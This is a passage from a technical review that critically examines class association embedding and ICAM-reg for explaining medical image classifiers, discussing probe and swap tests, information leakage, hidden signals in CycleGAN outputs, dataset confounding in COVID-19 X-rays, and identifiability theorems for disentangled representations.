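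On the first set of brain scans and on the faces, class association embedding leads by 12.7 and 8.4 points, well beyond the spread. On the chest X-rays it leads by only 2.3 points, or about 14 of the 624 images, which is less than either method's standard deviation. On the second set of brain scans it leads by 1.6 points, which is no larger than ICAM-reg's standard deviation there. Xie and colleagues overstate the last two results when they write that their method "drastically outperformed" ICAM-reg on all the test datasets.

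The standard deviations also measure only how much accuracy varied when the forest was trained on different parts of one set of codes. Retraining ICAM-reg or class association embedding from a new random start might change the scores by more than that.

Using a random forest as the probe may favour the shorter code. Class association embedding has eight numbers in its class code, while ICAM's design for a single brain slice has 80. A random forest usually considers only a random selection of the entries at each split, so it can perform poorly when the information is spread thinly over many of them. ICAM-reg's own classification layer combines all the entries at once. Its accuracy on these datasets would show whether the forest missed anything, but Xie and colleagues don't report it.

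### Swapping the codes

In the swap test, they exchanged class codes between test images of different classes and counted how often ResNet50 gave the intended class.

| Dataset | Training images | ICAM-reg | Class association embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 32,000 | 60.0% | 92.3% |
| Brain tumours, first set | 2,400 | 37.3% | 88.8% |
| Brain tumours, second set | 5,108 | 15.7% | 91.8% |
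| Chest X-rays | 5,232 | 38.0% | 91.8% |
| Faces | 47,009 | 82.2% | 98.5% |

On every dataset except the retinal scans, the gap is wider than in the probe test. On the chest X-rays, where the methods differed little in the probe test, class association embedding succeeds more than twice as often.

The contrast is clearest on the second set of brain scans, where the probe predicts the class from ICAM-reg's code with 95.8% accuracy, but swapping the code produces the intended answer in only 15.7% of cases. Guessing would already be right 84.3% of the time, but the probe still avoids nearly three quarters of the errors that guessing would make. For class association embedding, the two measures never differ by more than 8.2 percentage points.

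A code's readability is therefore a poor guide to its effectiveness. ICAM-reg's most readable codes were the least effective, while its least readable codes, from the retinal scans, came second in the swap test. For the second set of brain scans, the label claim holds but the output claim fails.

The chance level is less obvious in a swap test. If the swap left every image unchanged, ResNet50 would normally predict the original class, and the success rate would be close to zero. If ResNet50 predicted the same class for every generated image, the success rate would depend on the mix of classes.

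Suppose each test image receives one class code from the other class, and ResNet50 labels every result abnormal. Only the normal images were supposed to become abnormal, so the success rate equals their share of the test set:

- Second set of brain scans: 302 / 1,925 = 15.7%
- Chest X-rays: 234 / 624 = 37.5%

The reported rates are 15.7% and 38.0%. They may mean that ResNet50 labelled nearly every picture from ICAM-reg's generator as diseased on these two datasets. They may also be a coincidence, because Xie and colleagues don't give separate rates for the two directions or describe how they paired the images.

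That could happen in two ways. ICAM-reg might add disease successfully but fail to remove it, perhaps because the individual code still contains the tumour. Or its generated pictures might contain blurring or other flaws that ResNet50 classifies as disease, whichever class code the generator receives. In the second case, the swap test would provide little evidence about the class code.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving ResNet50 the images that ICAM-reg reconstructs without any swap, a simple control that Xie and colleagues do not report. If ResNet50 labelled reconstructions of normal brains as tumours, the generator would be at fault.

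The saliency scores also suggest that ICAM-reg's class space had learned something relevant. In the masking test, ICAM-reg came third or fourth of the ten methods on every dataset by AOPC. On the chest X-rays it scored 0.883, close to class association embedding's 0.917, although its swaps succeeded only 38.0% of the time. Its changes apparently often fell in places that affected ResNet50, even when they did not produce the intended class.

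The swap results show only that ICAM-reg, as Xie and colleagues trained it, did not reliably change ResNet50's answers on medical images. This is a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Neither the probe nor the swap test can establish whether either method's codes contain the features that ResNet50 uses.

### The proposed causes

Xie and colleagues offer two causes for the difference, but they report no experiment that tests either one separately by adding a component to ICAM-reg or removing one from their own method.

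One is greedy feature selection. They argue that earlier methods, including ICAM-reg, choose latent features one at a time and end up with a poor combination, whereas their training gathers the features together. This is true of StylEx but not of ICAM-reg, which learns its whole class code at once and draws complete codes when it explains a single scan.

The other is the missing recovery loss on the individual code, which they blame for irregularities in ICAM-reg's class space.

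ICAM-reg has a partial substitute, a cycle loss with a weight of 100 that strongly penalises any anatomy lost in the swap. This loss doesn't require the two individual codes to be equal, so Xie and colleagues may be right that the space is less regular, but the loss still limits how those codes can change.

They also observe that in the plots of ICAM-reg's codes, all the classes collapse into a shape like a single Gaussian. ICAM-reg's KL term is designed to encourage this. Two classes can still be perfectly separate in such a space, with one on each side of a plane through the middle. The probe scored 95.8% on the second set of brain scans, which shows that the class can be recovered from a code that looks shapeless in a two-dimensional plot.

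In Bass and colleagues' plots of UK Biobank data, adding the layer that predicts age separated the codes of young and old people better than ICAM had, but they also acknowledged that the separation was incomplete even on large datasets.

Another possibility is that ICAM-reg learned the training images but did not generalise. Xie and colleagues point out that its training enforces successful changes of class, yet it performed poorly on test images. They don't give its success rate on the training images, and they plot its codes only for the test images, so their results can't show whether it failed to generalise or never worked on these datasets.

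The dataset sizes fit this explanation. ICAM-reg's two best swap results came from the two datasets with more than 30,000 training images, and its three worst came from those with fewer than 6,000. Class association embedding also did better with more data, but its results dropped far less on the small datasets. The five datasets differ in many other ways, so this pattern can't establish the cause, but Bass and colleagues also describe ICAM as challenging to apply to small and diverse datasets.

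### ICAM-reg's own results on changing the class

In 2021, Bass and colleagues reported that their network "consistently changes the class" of its input images. They trained an independent classifier on real UK Biobank scans to distinguish people aged 45–60 from those aged 70–80, then gave it scans that ICAM had translated from one group to the other.

The classifier labelled 86.5% of the scans translated from young to old as old, slightly more than the 85.9% of real old scans it labelled correctly. In the other direction, it labelled 82.2% of the translated scans as young, compared with 93.8% of real young scans. (ICAM-reg's identical swap rate on faces is a coincidence.) VA-GAN translates only from old to young, and the classifier labelled 12.2% of its translated scans as young.

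"Consistently" is a little strong for a method that fails on about one scan in six. Bass and colleagues are more cautious in their journal version, where they set out to verify whether the model "plausibly changes the image class". The results are still far better than the 15.7% and 37.3% that Xie and colleagues found on brain tumours.

The figures come from ICAM without the layer that predicts a number such as age. That shouldn't matter much for the comparison, because all five of Xie and colleagues' tasks involve only classes.

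Other differences could matter more. Bass and colleagues left out people between 60 and 70, so the two groups were easier to tell apart. They had about 10,600 training scans, all aligned to a standard brain. The second set of tumour scans has roughly half as many, and the first has less than a quarter as many. Their independent classifier also had the same design as ICAM's class encoder, so the two networks may respond to similar features. ResNet50 has a different design and might not respond to the same changes.

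The kind of change also differs, since ageing alters much of the brain slightly, while removing a large tumour means redrawing a whole region. On tumour scans, ICAM's map penalty could lead the generator to make changes in the right place that are too weak to alter the classifier's prediction. That would also explain why ICAM-reg's saliency maps did better than its swaps.

### Was the comparison fair?

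Bass and colleagues designed ICAM-reg for brain scans and chose its loss weights using artificial lesions in two-dimensional slices. They changed these weights when they had less data. For the Alzheimer's scans, they reduced the reconstruction weight from 100 to 10, raised the classification weight from 10 to 20, and trained the networks for a further 200 passes through the data.

Bass and colleagues found that ICAM did not work well on newborns' scans that had only been rotated and shifted into alignment, so they had to warp each scan to match a template. They also removed the skull and the fluid-filled spaces. Xie and colleagues mention only cropping, resizing and random mirroring for their five datasets.

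Xie and colleagues used the same hyperparameters (settings such as the loss weights and the length of the code) for class association embedding on all five datasets. This counts in the method's favour, because it worked without adjustment for each kind of image. But it's unclear whether they adjusted ICAM-reg at all. If they kept its published loss weights, they compared a method set up for their own images with one set up for artificial brain lesions.

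ICAM-reg's design for brain scans can't fully explain its results, because it did best on faces and its two lowest success rates were on brain scans. Differences in the amount of data, the size of the change or the settings seem more likely reasons than the part of the body shown.

The two methods were also meant to explain different things. ICAM-reg contains its own classifier, and Bass and colleagues never presented its class code as a description of a separate ResNet50. In the saliency comparison, Xie and colleagues made an exception for TS-CAM, which also builds its own classifier, by not applying it to the ResNet50. They made no such exception for ICAM-reg.

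This objection has limited force, because a well-trained ResNet50 should usually have detected a convincing tumour if ICAM-reg had drawn one, even though it was not ICAM-reg's own classifier. Still, the swapped images should have been run through ICAM-reg's classifier as well. If that classifier's predictions had changed while ResNet50's had not, the class code would control its own classifier, but the effect would not transfer to another.

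Xie and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, as most researchers do when they test their own method. They presumably knew it better than they knew ICAM-reg, and a weak baseline would make it look stronger. There is no sign that they handicapped ICAM-reg on purpose, and its third and fourth places in the saliency comparison suggest that their version worked at least in part. But without its settings, readers can't tell how close it came to its best performance.

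No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison, though most of the materials are public. Bass and colleagues have released ICAM's code, and xrt11's repository provides the code for class association embedding and links to the training and test images. The repository's instructions don't cover ICAM-reg, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose ICAM-reg's settings again. A repeat that tuned both methods on separate validation images, trained each several times and reported the swap results in each direction would show how much of the gap comes from the methods themselves.

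## Other ways the separation fails: leakage, hidden signals and confounded labels

ICAM-reg's swaps may have failed because its individual code still contained the tumour. The usual tests can miss class information left in the individual code. They can also miss information hidden in the generated images, and features wrongly placed in the class code because of how the data were collected. Even if a model has none of these faults, the split it finds may not be the only possible one.

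### An adversary at chance does not prove that the information is gone

CSVAE and ICAM both train the individual code s against an adversary, but the adversary's failure to predict the class y does not prove that s contains no class information. For any classifier r that predicts y from s,

I(s; y) ≥ H(y) − E[−log r(y | s)]

The right-hand side is H(y), the uncertainty about the class, minus the classifier's average loss. If the classifier predicts well, s must therefore contain class information. A classifier that only guesses has a loss of at least H(y), which makes the lower bound zero or negative. Such a bound holds for any s, because information is never negative.

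The encoder also trains against only one adversary, whose weights keep changing. It can lower that adversary's accuracy by storing class information in a form the adversary has not yet learned to detect.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how much information an adversary can miss. They trained networks to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's code. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and wording.

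After 50 passes through the sentiment data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its codes. With the same design and the same tweets as the adversary, the attacker reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

| Main task | Information to remove | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
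|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the sentiment task, but less than a sixth of it for gender. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because attackers that Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested entirely within the original training data still reached accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%.

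They tried several remedies:

- Larger adversaries helped with gender and age, but not with race in the sentiment task.
- Giving the adversary more weight also helped in some cases, but with the largest weight they tried, the network could no longer predict sentiment at all.
- Five adversaries working at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the main task would not train.

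The problem was worse when race correlated with sentiment in the training tweets. In that case, larger adversaries raised the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%, although using five adversaries together lowered it to 58.6%.

These experiments are old and used short texts, so image models may behave differently. But an individual code has to retain far more than a sentiment code does, because the generator needs it to redraw the whole image, and this gives class information more ways to remain. Elazar and Goldberg also found that when the attackers consistently identified the race of a tweet's author, the tweet tended to contain rarer words, which may have had too little influence on training. An adversary might miss rare signs of a disease for the same reason.

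### Erasing the information exactly

Later methods replace the adversary with a calculation. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, projects the code to remove the direction that classifier uses, and repeats until linear classifiers can no longer predict the attribute.

Belrose and colleagues found a way to do this in one step in *LEACE* (2023). For two classes, the condition they need to meet is

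E[s | y = 1] = E[s | y = 0]

This means the average code is the same in both classes. When the averages are equal, no linear classifier that uses the code can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than one that ignores it. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the codes, measured by average squared distance.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one entry of s is 0 for every healthy patient and either +1 or −1, equally often, for pneumonia patients. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would leave this entry unchanged. Yet checking whether the entry is zero is enough to identify every patient's class. A generator is a nonlinear network, so it could use such an entry to draw an opacity.

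Some image models do better than the Twitter networks. The probe that Jung and colleagues ran on iCaps did no better than guessing on three datasets. In *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022) used an adversary to remove information about which dataset an X-ray came from, then fitted a separate linear classifier to the finished codes. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random member of a group a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Their classifier's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.57, depending on the network and how the images were prepared, compared with 0.80 to 0.97 without the adversary. A more flexible classifier might have found more of that information.

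### Has anyone probed the individual code of class association embedding?

The 2023 and 2024 papers on class association embedding report no probe of the individual code. Xie and colleagues say their training is meant to minimise class-associated features in that code, so the missing test concerns the method's main objective. In its news release on the method's 2026 successor, the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes the individual part as holding "personalized features irrelevant to model decisions", but mentions no test of this either.

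The swap tests do not rule out leakage, because the generator can produce an image that matches the new class code even when the individual code still contains information about the old class.

Leakage would still affect the explanations. If s retains the faint edge of an opacity and the generator draws that edge regardless of the class code, the edge appears in both the original and the altered image. Subtracting one image from the other removes the edge from the saliency map, even if the target classifier relies on it.

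Two tests would help. One is to train a probe on the individual codes of the training images and measure its accuracy on the test images. The test images are essential because the code has over a million entries, so a simple probe could memorise a few thousand training examples without learning a pattern that generalises. The probe should also be a network that can detect spatial patterns, since the code is a grid.

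The other test is to combine every individual code with the same healthy class code and run the target classifier on the generated images. If the classifier gives pneumonia a higher probability when the individual code comes from a pneumonia patient, that code contains class information that the generator uses. This test would miss class information that the generator ignores, but it measures the part of the leakage that matters for an explanation.

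### Hiding the original in the altered image

A network can satisfy a cycle loss by hiding details of the original in the altered image, where people can't see them.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found this in CycleGAN, the model that Zhu and colleagues used to turn horses into zebras, and reported it in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) They trained the model on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. CycleGAN's map showed the roof as plain grey, but when the model turned the map back into a photograph, every dot reappeared.

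Increasing the contrast of the map revealed fine variation in areas that had looked uniform. To find out whether this variation held the missing details, Chu and colleagues added noise z to the map and measured the effect on the returned photograph:

V = E‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁

Here F turns a photograph x into a map and G turns a map into a photograph. V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained signal, not in the visible map.

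In another experiment, they edited a tree into a field at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both small changes to the original map, the photograph generated from it contained both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree.

CycleGAN hides information because many photographs correspond to one map. A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, but the cycle loss penalises the model for failing to reconstruct them. Chu and colleagues compare the training to an adversarial attack in which both networks are trained to make the attack succeed. F learns to make tiny changes to the map that control G's output, and G becomes more sensitive to them as training goes on.

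Removing a disease creates the same imbalance. In class association embedding, the original class code can restore some of the lost detail, but it has only eight numbers, which can hold at most 256 bits at the usual 32 bits each. A 256 × 256 image could store 65,536 bits if each pixel were either made one brightness level higher or left unchanged, and the encoder could recover those bits as part of the individual code.

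A hidden signal in a swapped image might also change the target classifier's prediction. Xie and colleagues do not report adding noise to their swapped images or compressing them. If either step often reversed the prediction, invisible detail would be a likely cause. If it stopped the model from recovering the original image but left the prediction unchanged, the swapped image would contain information that viewers can't see, but the classifier would not depend on it.

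### Attempts to prevent hiding

*High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) tested a direct remedy on a model that changes attributes of a face. It applies a random alteration A to the edited picture before the model changes it back:

E‖A(x) − G(A(G(x, Δ)), −Δ)‖₁

where Δ is the requested edit and −Δ reverses it. The hope is that A will scramble the hidden signal. Flipping the picture, changing its colours, and rotating or resizing it all failed, because the network found ways to hide information that survived these alterations. Random noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces lost much of their fine detail.

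Chu and colleagues suggested storing the extra information separately, such as in a fourth channel alongside the map's three colour channels, so that the network no longer has to hide it. A large enough class code serves this purpose, but a larger code can also absorb more features unrelated to the class.

### When the generator ignores a code

Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, studied models that learn from pairs of images known to share something, such as two views of the same type of car. In the terms used for class codes, the car type is the class and c should encode it, while s should encode the viewpoint. For two images x₁ and x₂ of the same type, they exchange the class codes and require the original images to return:

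‖x₁ − G(c₂, s₁)‖² + ‖x₂ − G(c₁, s₂)‖²

If s has enough entries, the encoder can copy the whole image into it. G can then ignore c and still reduce this loss to zero. The group's later paper, *Understanding Degeneracies and Ambiguities in Attribute Transfer* (2018), names this the shortcut problem. (The "shortcut" here is a way for the model to satisfy its training loss, not a misleading feature such as a scanner mark.)

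Szabó and colleagues address this problem with a discriminator that takes pairs of images as input. Real pairs contain two images of the same type of car. Generated pairs contain a real image x₁ and the combination G(c₁, s₃), where s₃ comes from an unrelated image. To pass as real, the combination must show the same type of car as x₁. Since s₃ contains no information about that car, the generator has to use c₁.

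The classification loss in class association embedding serves the same purpose, and the high swap rates show that its generator uses the class code. But neither remedy removes all class information from s.

### The same individual code can mean different things in different classes

Szabó and colleagues also proved that a split can fail even when the generator uses both codes and s contains no class information. They call this the reference ambiguity.

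Their example has two types of car, photographed equally often from every angle between −180° and 180°. A model might record the true angle for one type and the angle with its sign reversed for the other. The recorded angles have the same distribution for both types, so they don't reveal the type. The generator can learn to undo the reversal when it draws the second type, so every image comes out correctly. But if a user transfers the viewpoint from a car of the first type at 30° to a car of the second type, the second car appears at −30°.

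Their proposition applies whenever at least two values of the varying factor are equally probable. Even with unlimited data, an encoder and decoder can then reproduce the distribution of the training pairs exactly without separating the factors.

The same could happen with X-rays. Suppose patients lean slightly left or right equally often in both classes. For healthy patients, s is −1 for a left lean and +1 for a right lean, and for pneumonia patients it is the reverse. This model meets all three requirements for a good split: the individual code reveals nothing about the class, the two codes are independent, and every combination gives a realistic image. Yet replacing the class code of a healthy patient who leans left with a pneumonia code generates an image of a patient who leans right.

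The six losses of class association embedding would not penalize this error. The swapped image looks real and belongs to the intended class, the encoders recover both codes from it, and restoring the original class code brings back the left lean. ICAM's penalty on the size of the change would discourage the error, because moving the whole body changes many pixels.

The 2018 paper reports, as a somewhat surprising result, that trained networks often avoid the ambiguity in practice. One likely reason is that networks which process images as grids tend to keep features in place, and reversing an angle for only one class is more complicated. In the pictures that Xie and colleagues show, outlines and skull shapes follow the individual code, which also suggests that large errors of this kind are uncommon. Subtle features, such as the texture of normal tissue, would be harder to check by eye.

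### When the class label also identifies the source

A class code can be wrong even when the model separates the codes perfectly, because the label may correlate with something besides the disease, such as the source of a COVID-19 X-ray.

COVIDx, a collection that many researchers used early in the pandemic, combines five smaller datasets. Trivedi and colleagues used one image per patient:

| Source | Normal | Other pneumonia | COVID-19 |
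|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 8,851 | 6,012 | 0 |
| The four other datasets | 0 | 28 | 421 |

A rule that labelled every image from outside RSNA as COVID-19 would find all 421 cases and mislabel only 28 of the 15,312 images, without using any information from the lungs.

The source is easy to recognise. Trivedi and colleagues identified it with an AUC of 0.75 using only the number of pixels at each brightness level, and with an AUC of 0.95 using features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. When they kept only the lungs and equalised the contrast, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Much of the difference between sources was therefore either inside the lungs or in what this preparation left behind.

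They then trained small classifiers on features from three existing networks to distinguish normal images, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. In one version, they trained an adversary to predict the source dataset from a code of 64 numbers, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. They fully retrained the adversary after each pass through the data, which made the results more consistent. The final test used 31,530 X-rays from Chinese hospitals that contributed no training data.

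| Network supplying the features | Version | Source AUC | Diagnosis AUC, COVIDx | Diagnosis AUC, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on chest X-rays | ordinary | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| | lungs only, equal contrast | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| | with adversary | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs | ordinary | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| | lungs only, equal contrast | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
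| | with adversary | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| COVID-Net, trained on COVIDx | ordinary | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| | lungs only, equal contrast | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| | with adversary | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

With features from the network trained on chest X-rays, the ordinary classifier did very well on COVIDx but little better than guessing at the new hospitals. The adversary made diagnosis worse on COVIDx but better at the new hospitals, as we would expect if the classifier had been relying on the source of the images. Even so, an AUC of 0.68 or 0.73 is far too low for a diagnostic tool.

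The source AUC of 0.56 after adversarial training also makes the removal of source information look more complete than it can be. The diagnosis AUC of 0.90 is an average over three diagnoses, and no AUC can exceed 1, so the AUC for COVID-19 against the rest must be at least 0.70. Since nearly every image from outside RSNA shows COVID-19, the same features must separate RSNA from the other datasets with an AUC of at least about 0.66. The reported source AUC can still be 0.56 because it is an average over five sources.

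In COVIDx, the source and the diagnosis are almost the same variable, so a code with no information about the source could contain almost no information about COVID-19 either. The adversary can remove information about the source only by also removing information about the diagnosis, so the lasting remedy is to collect images of both classes at every hospital.

### What confounding does to a class code

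A class code trained on COVIDx labels would have to include whatever reveals the source, for the same reason it would include the scanner mark in the invented example. A swap would then give a healthy patient's image both diseased lungs and the look of another hospital's scanner.

The same applies to He and Gori's method, which swaps whatever is specific to each of two datasets. If the images of healthy people and patients come from different hospitals, the method also swaps features specific to each hospital's images and cannot separate them from signs of the disease.

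Applying Trivedi and colleagues' adversary to the class code would give cleaner pictures of the disease. But a classifier trained on COVIDx probably relies on the data source, and the adversary would hide that source from anyone examining the classifier.

Researchers can look for this kind of confounding without training a new model. *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI* warns that differences between hospitals can dominate a network's codes even when its test scores look strong. It recommends checking whether an image's nearest neighbours in the code space share its medical condition or its hospital, and colouring plots of the codes by hospital, device or patient group. Xie and colleagues coloured their plots only by class. Colouring them by scanner or hospital too, where the dataset records it, would show whether the codes group by disease or by source.

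A more recent remedy, *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), changes the classifier's training by adding noise to a latent code, with more noise in the entries that appear to carry a shortcut. Its tests include ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour matches the label in a chosen share of the training images. When colour matched the label in every training image, ordinary training gave 0% accuracy on test images where the match no longer held. The new method, SITAR, stayed at or above 70% however strong the match was. When there was no shortcut to remove, it was less accurate than ordinary training (69% against 74%).

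When colour and digit match perfectly, the training images alone can't show which one the label refers to. Any method that chooses the digit must rely on an assumption about what a shortcut looks like. That assumption may hold for coloured digits but fail for a disease whose real signs are simple and strongly tied to the label.

### Why images alone cannot determine the split

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a general result about such assumptions in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Unsupervised learning uses unlabeled images, and a disentangled representation has a separate entry for each independent factor behind those images.

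Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the true factors, with d at least 2 and a density that is the product of the densities of the individual factors. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- almost everywhere, every entry of f(z) changes when any entry of z changes.

So for every model that encodes the true factors, another mixes all of them and produces exactly the same images. No number of unlabelled images is enough to distinguish the two models.

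Two independent standard Gaussian factors give a simple example. Let z₁ be the size of a circle and z₂ its brightness, and define

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new entries are also independent standard Gaussians, but changing either one alters both size and brightness.

Under the theorem, disentanglement may still be possible in practice, but success must come from something besides the images, such as labels or the network's design. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that random starting points and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

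A model's architecture can influence which features end up in which code. Usman, Bashkirova and Saenko (2021) note that many leading image-translation methods build the division between shared and class-specific features into their architecture. The published version, *RIFT* (2023), cites an evaluation in which earlier methods failed to infer the division from some combinations of attributes. Class association embedding also has a built-in division, since its individual code is a large grid and its class code is a short list. This favours putting detailed spatial structure in the individual code and overall appearance in the class code, whether or not the disease fits that pattern.

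### What class labels determine and what they leave open

Class labels are supervision, so the theorem does not rule out a split based on them. Szabó and colleagues show what such supervision can achieve. If c must be the same for all images in a class, it can depend only on the class. If the individual code also contains no class information, c must differ between classes for the images to be reconstructed. The labels therefore determine c, up to a renaming of the classes.

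A class code that varies within a class is less certain. Labels alone leave at least three things open:

- Which code holds a feature unrelated to the class, such as the width of the ribcage.
- Whether a given individual code refers to the same anatomy in every class.
- How the entries of the class code divide up its features.

The last of these matters for finding a classifier's rule. In the example with the opacity and the scanner mark, one model might have an entry for each, while another might have one entry for their sum and one for their difference. Both describe the same images, but changing a single entry in the second model alters the opacity and the mark together, so an investigator can't easily test them one at a time.

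Later theorems give conditions under which labels do settle this. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2020) considers codes whose distribution depends on a known variable, such as the class, and whose entries are independent within each class. Under further technical conditions, the data determine every entry, apart from their order and a separate rescaling of each. If a code has n entries and the class changes the mean and spread of each, the theorem also requires 2n + 1 classes with sufficiently different distributions.

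CSVAE has such a distribution, with two code entries for each attribute, so the theorem would require five classes, but CSVAE has only two. A code of eight entries would require 17 classes. The datasets that Xie and colleagues used have between two and four classes, and class association embedding doesn't specify a distribution for its codes. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so a model that doesn't meet them may still have separated its features, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

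Training on pairs of images can separate whole groups of features without so many classes. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen and colleagues study pairs in which some features (the content) stay the same and others (the style) may change. They train an encoder to give both images in a pair the same code, while spreading the codes out as much as possible to retain information. Under their assumptions, the code recovers all of the content and none of the style, up to an invertible transformation. This holds even if the style depends on the content.

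The ideal pair of medical images would show the same patient with and without the disease, with nothing else changed. The features that stayed the same would determine the individual code, and the patient's anatomy would have the same meaning in both classes. Such pairs are rare. The repeated scans that Bass and colleagues used to test ICAM come close, but they were taken about two years apart, so a model trained on them would learn the effects of ageing as features of Alzheimer's disease.
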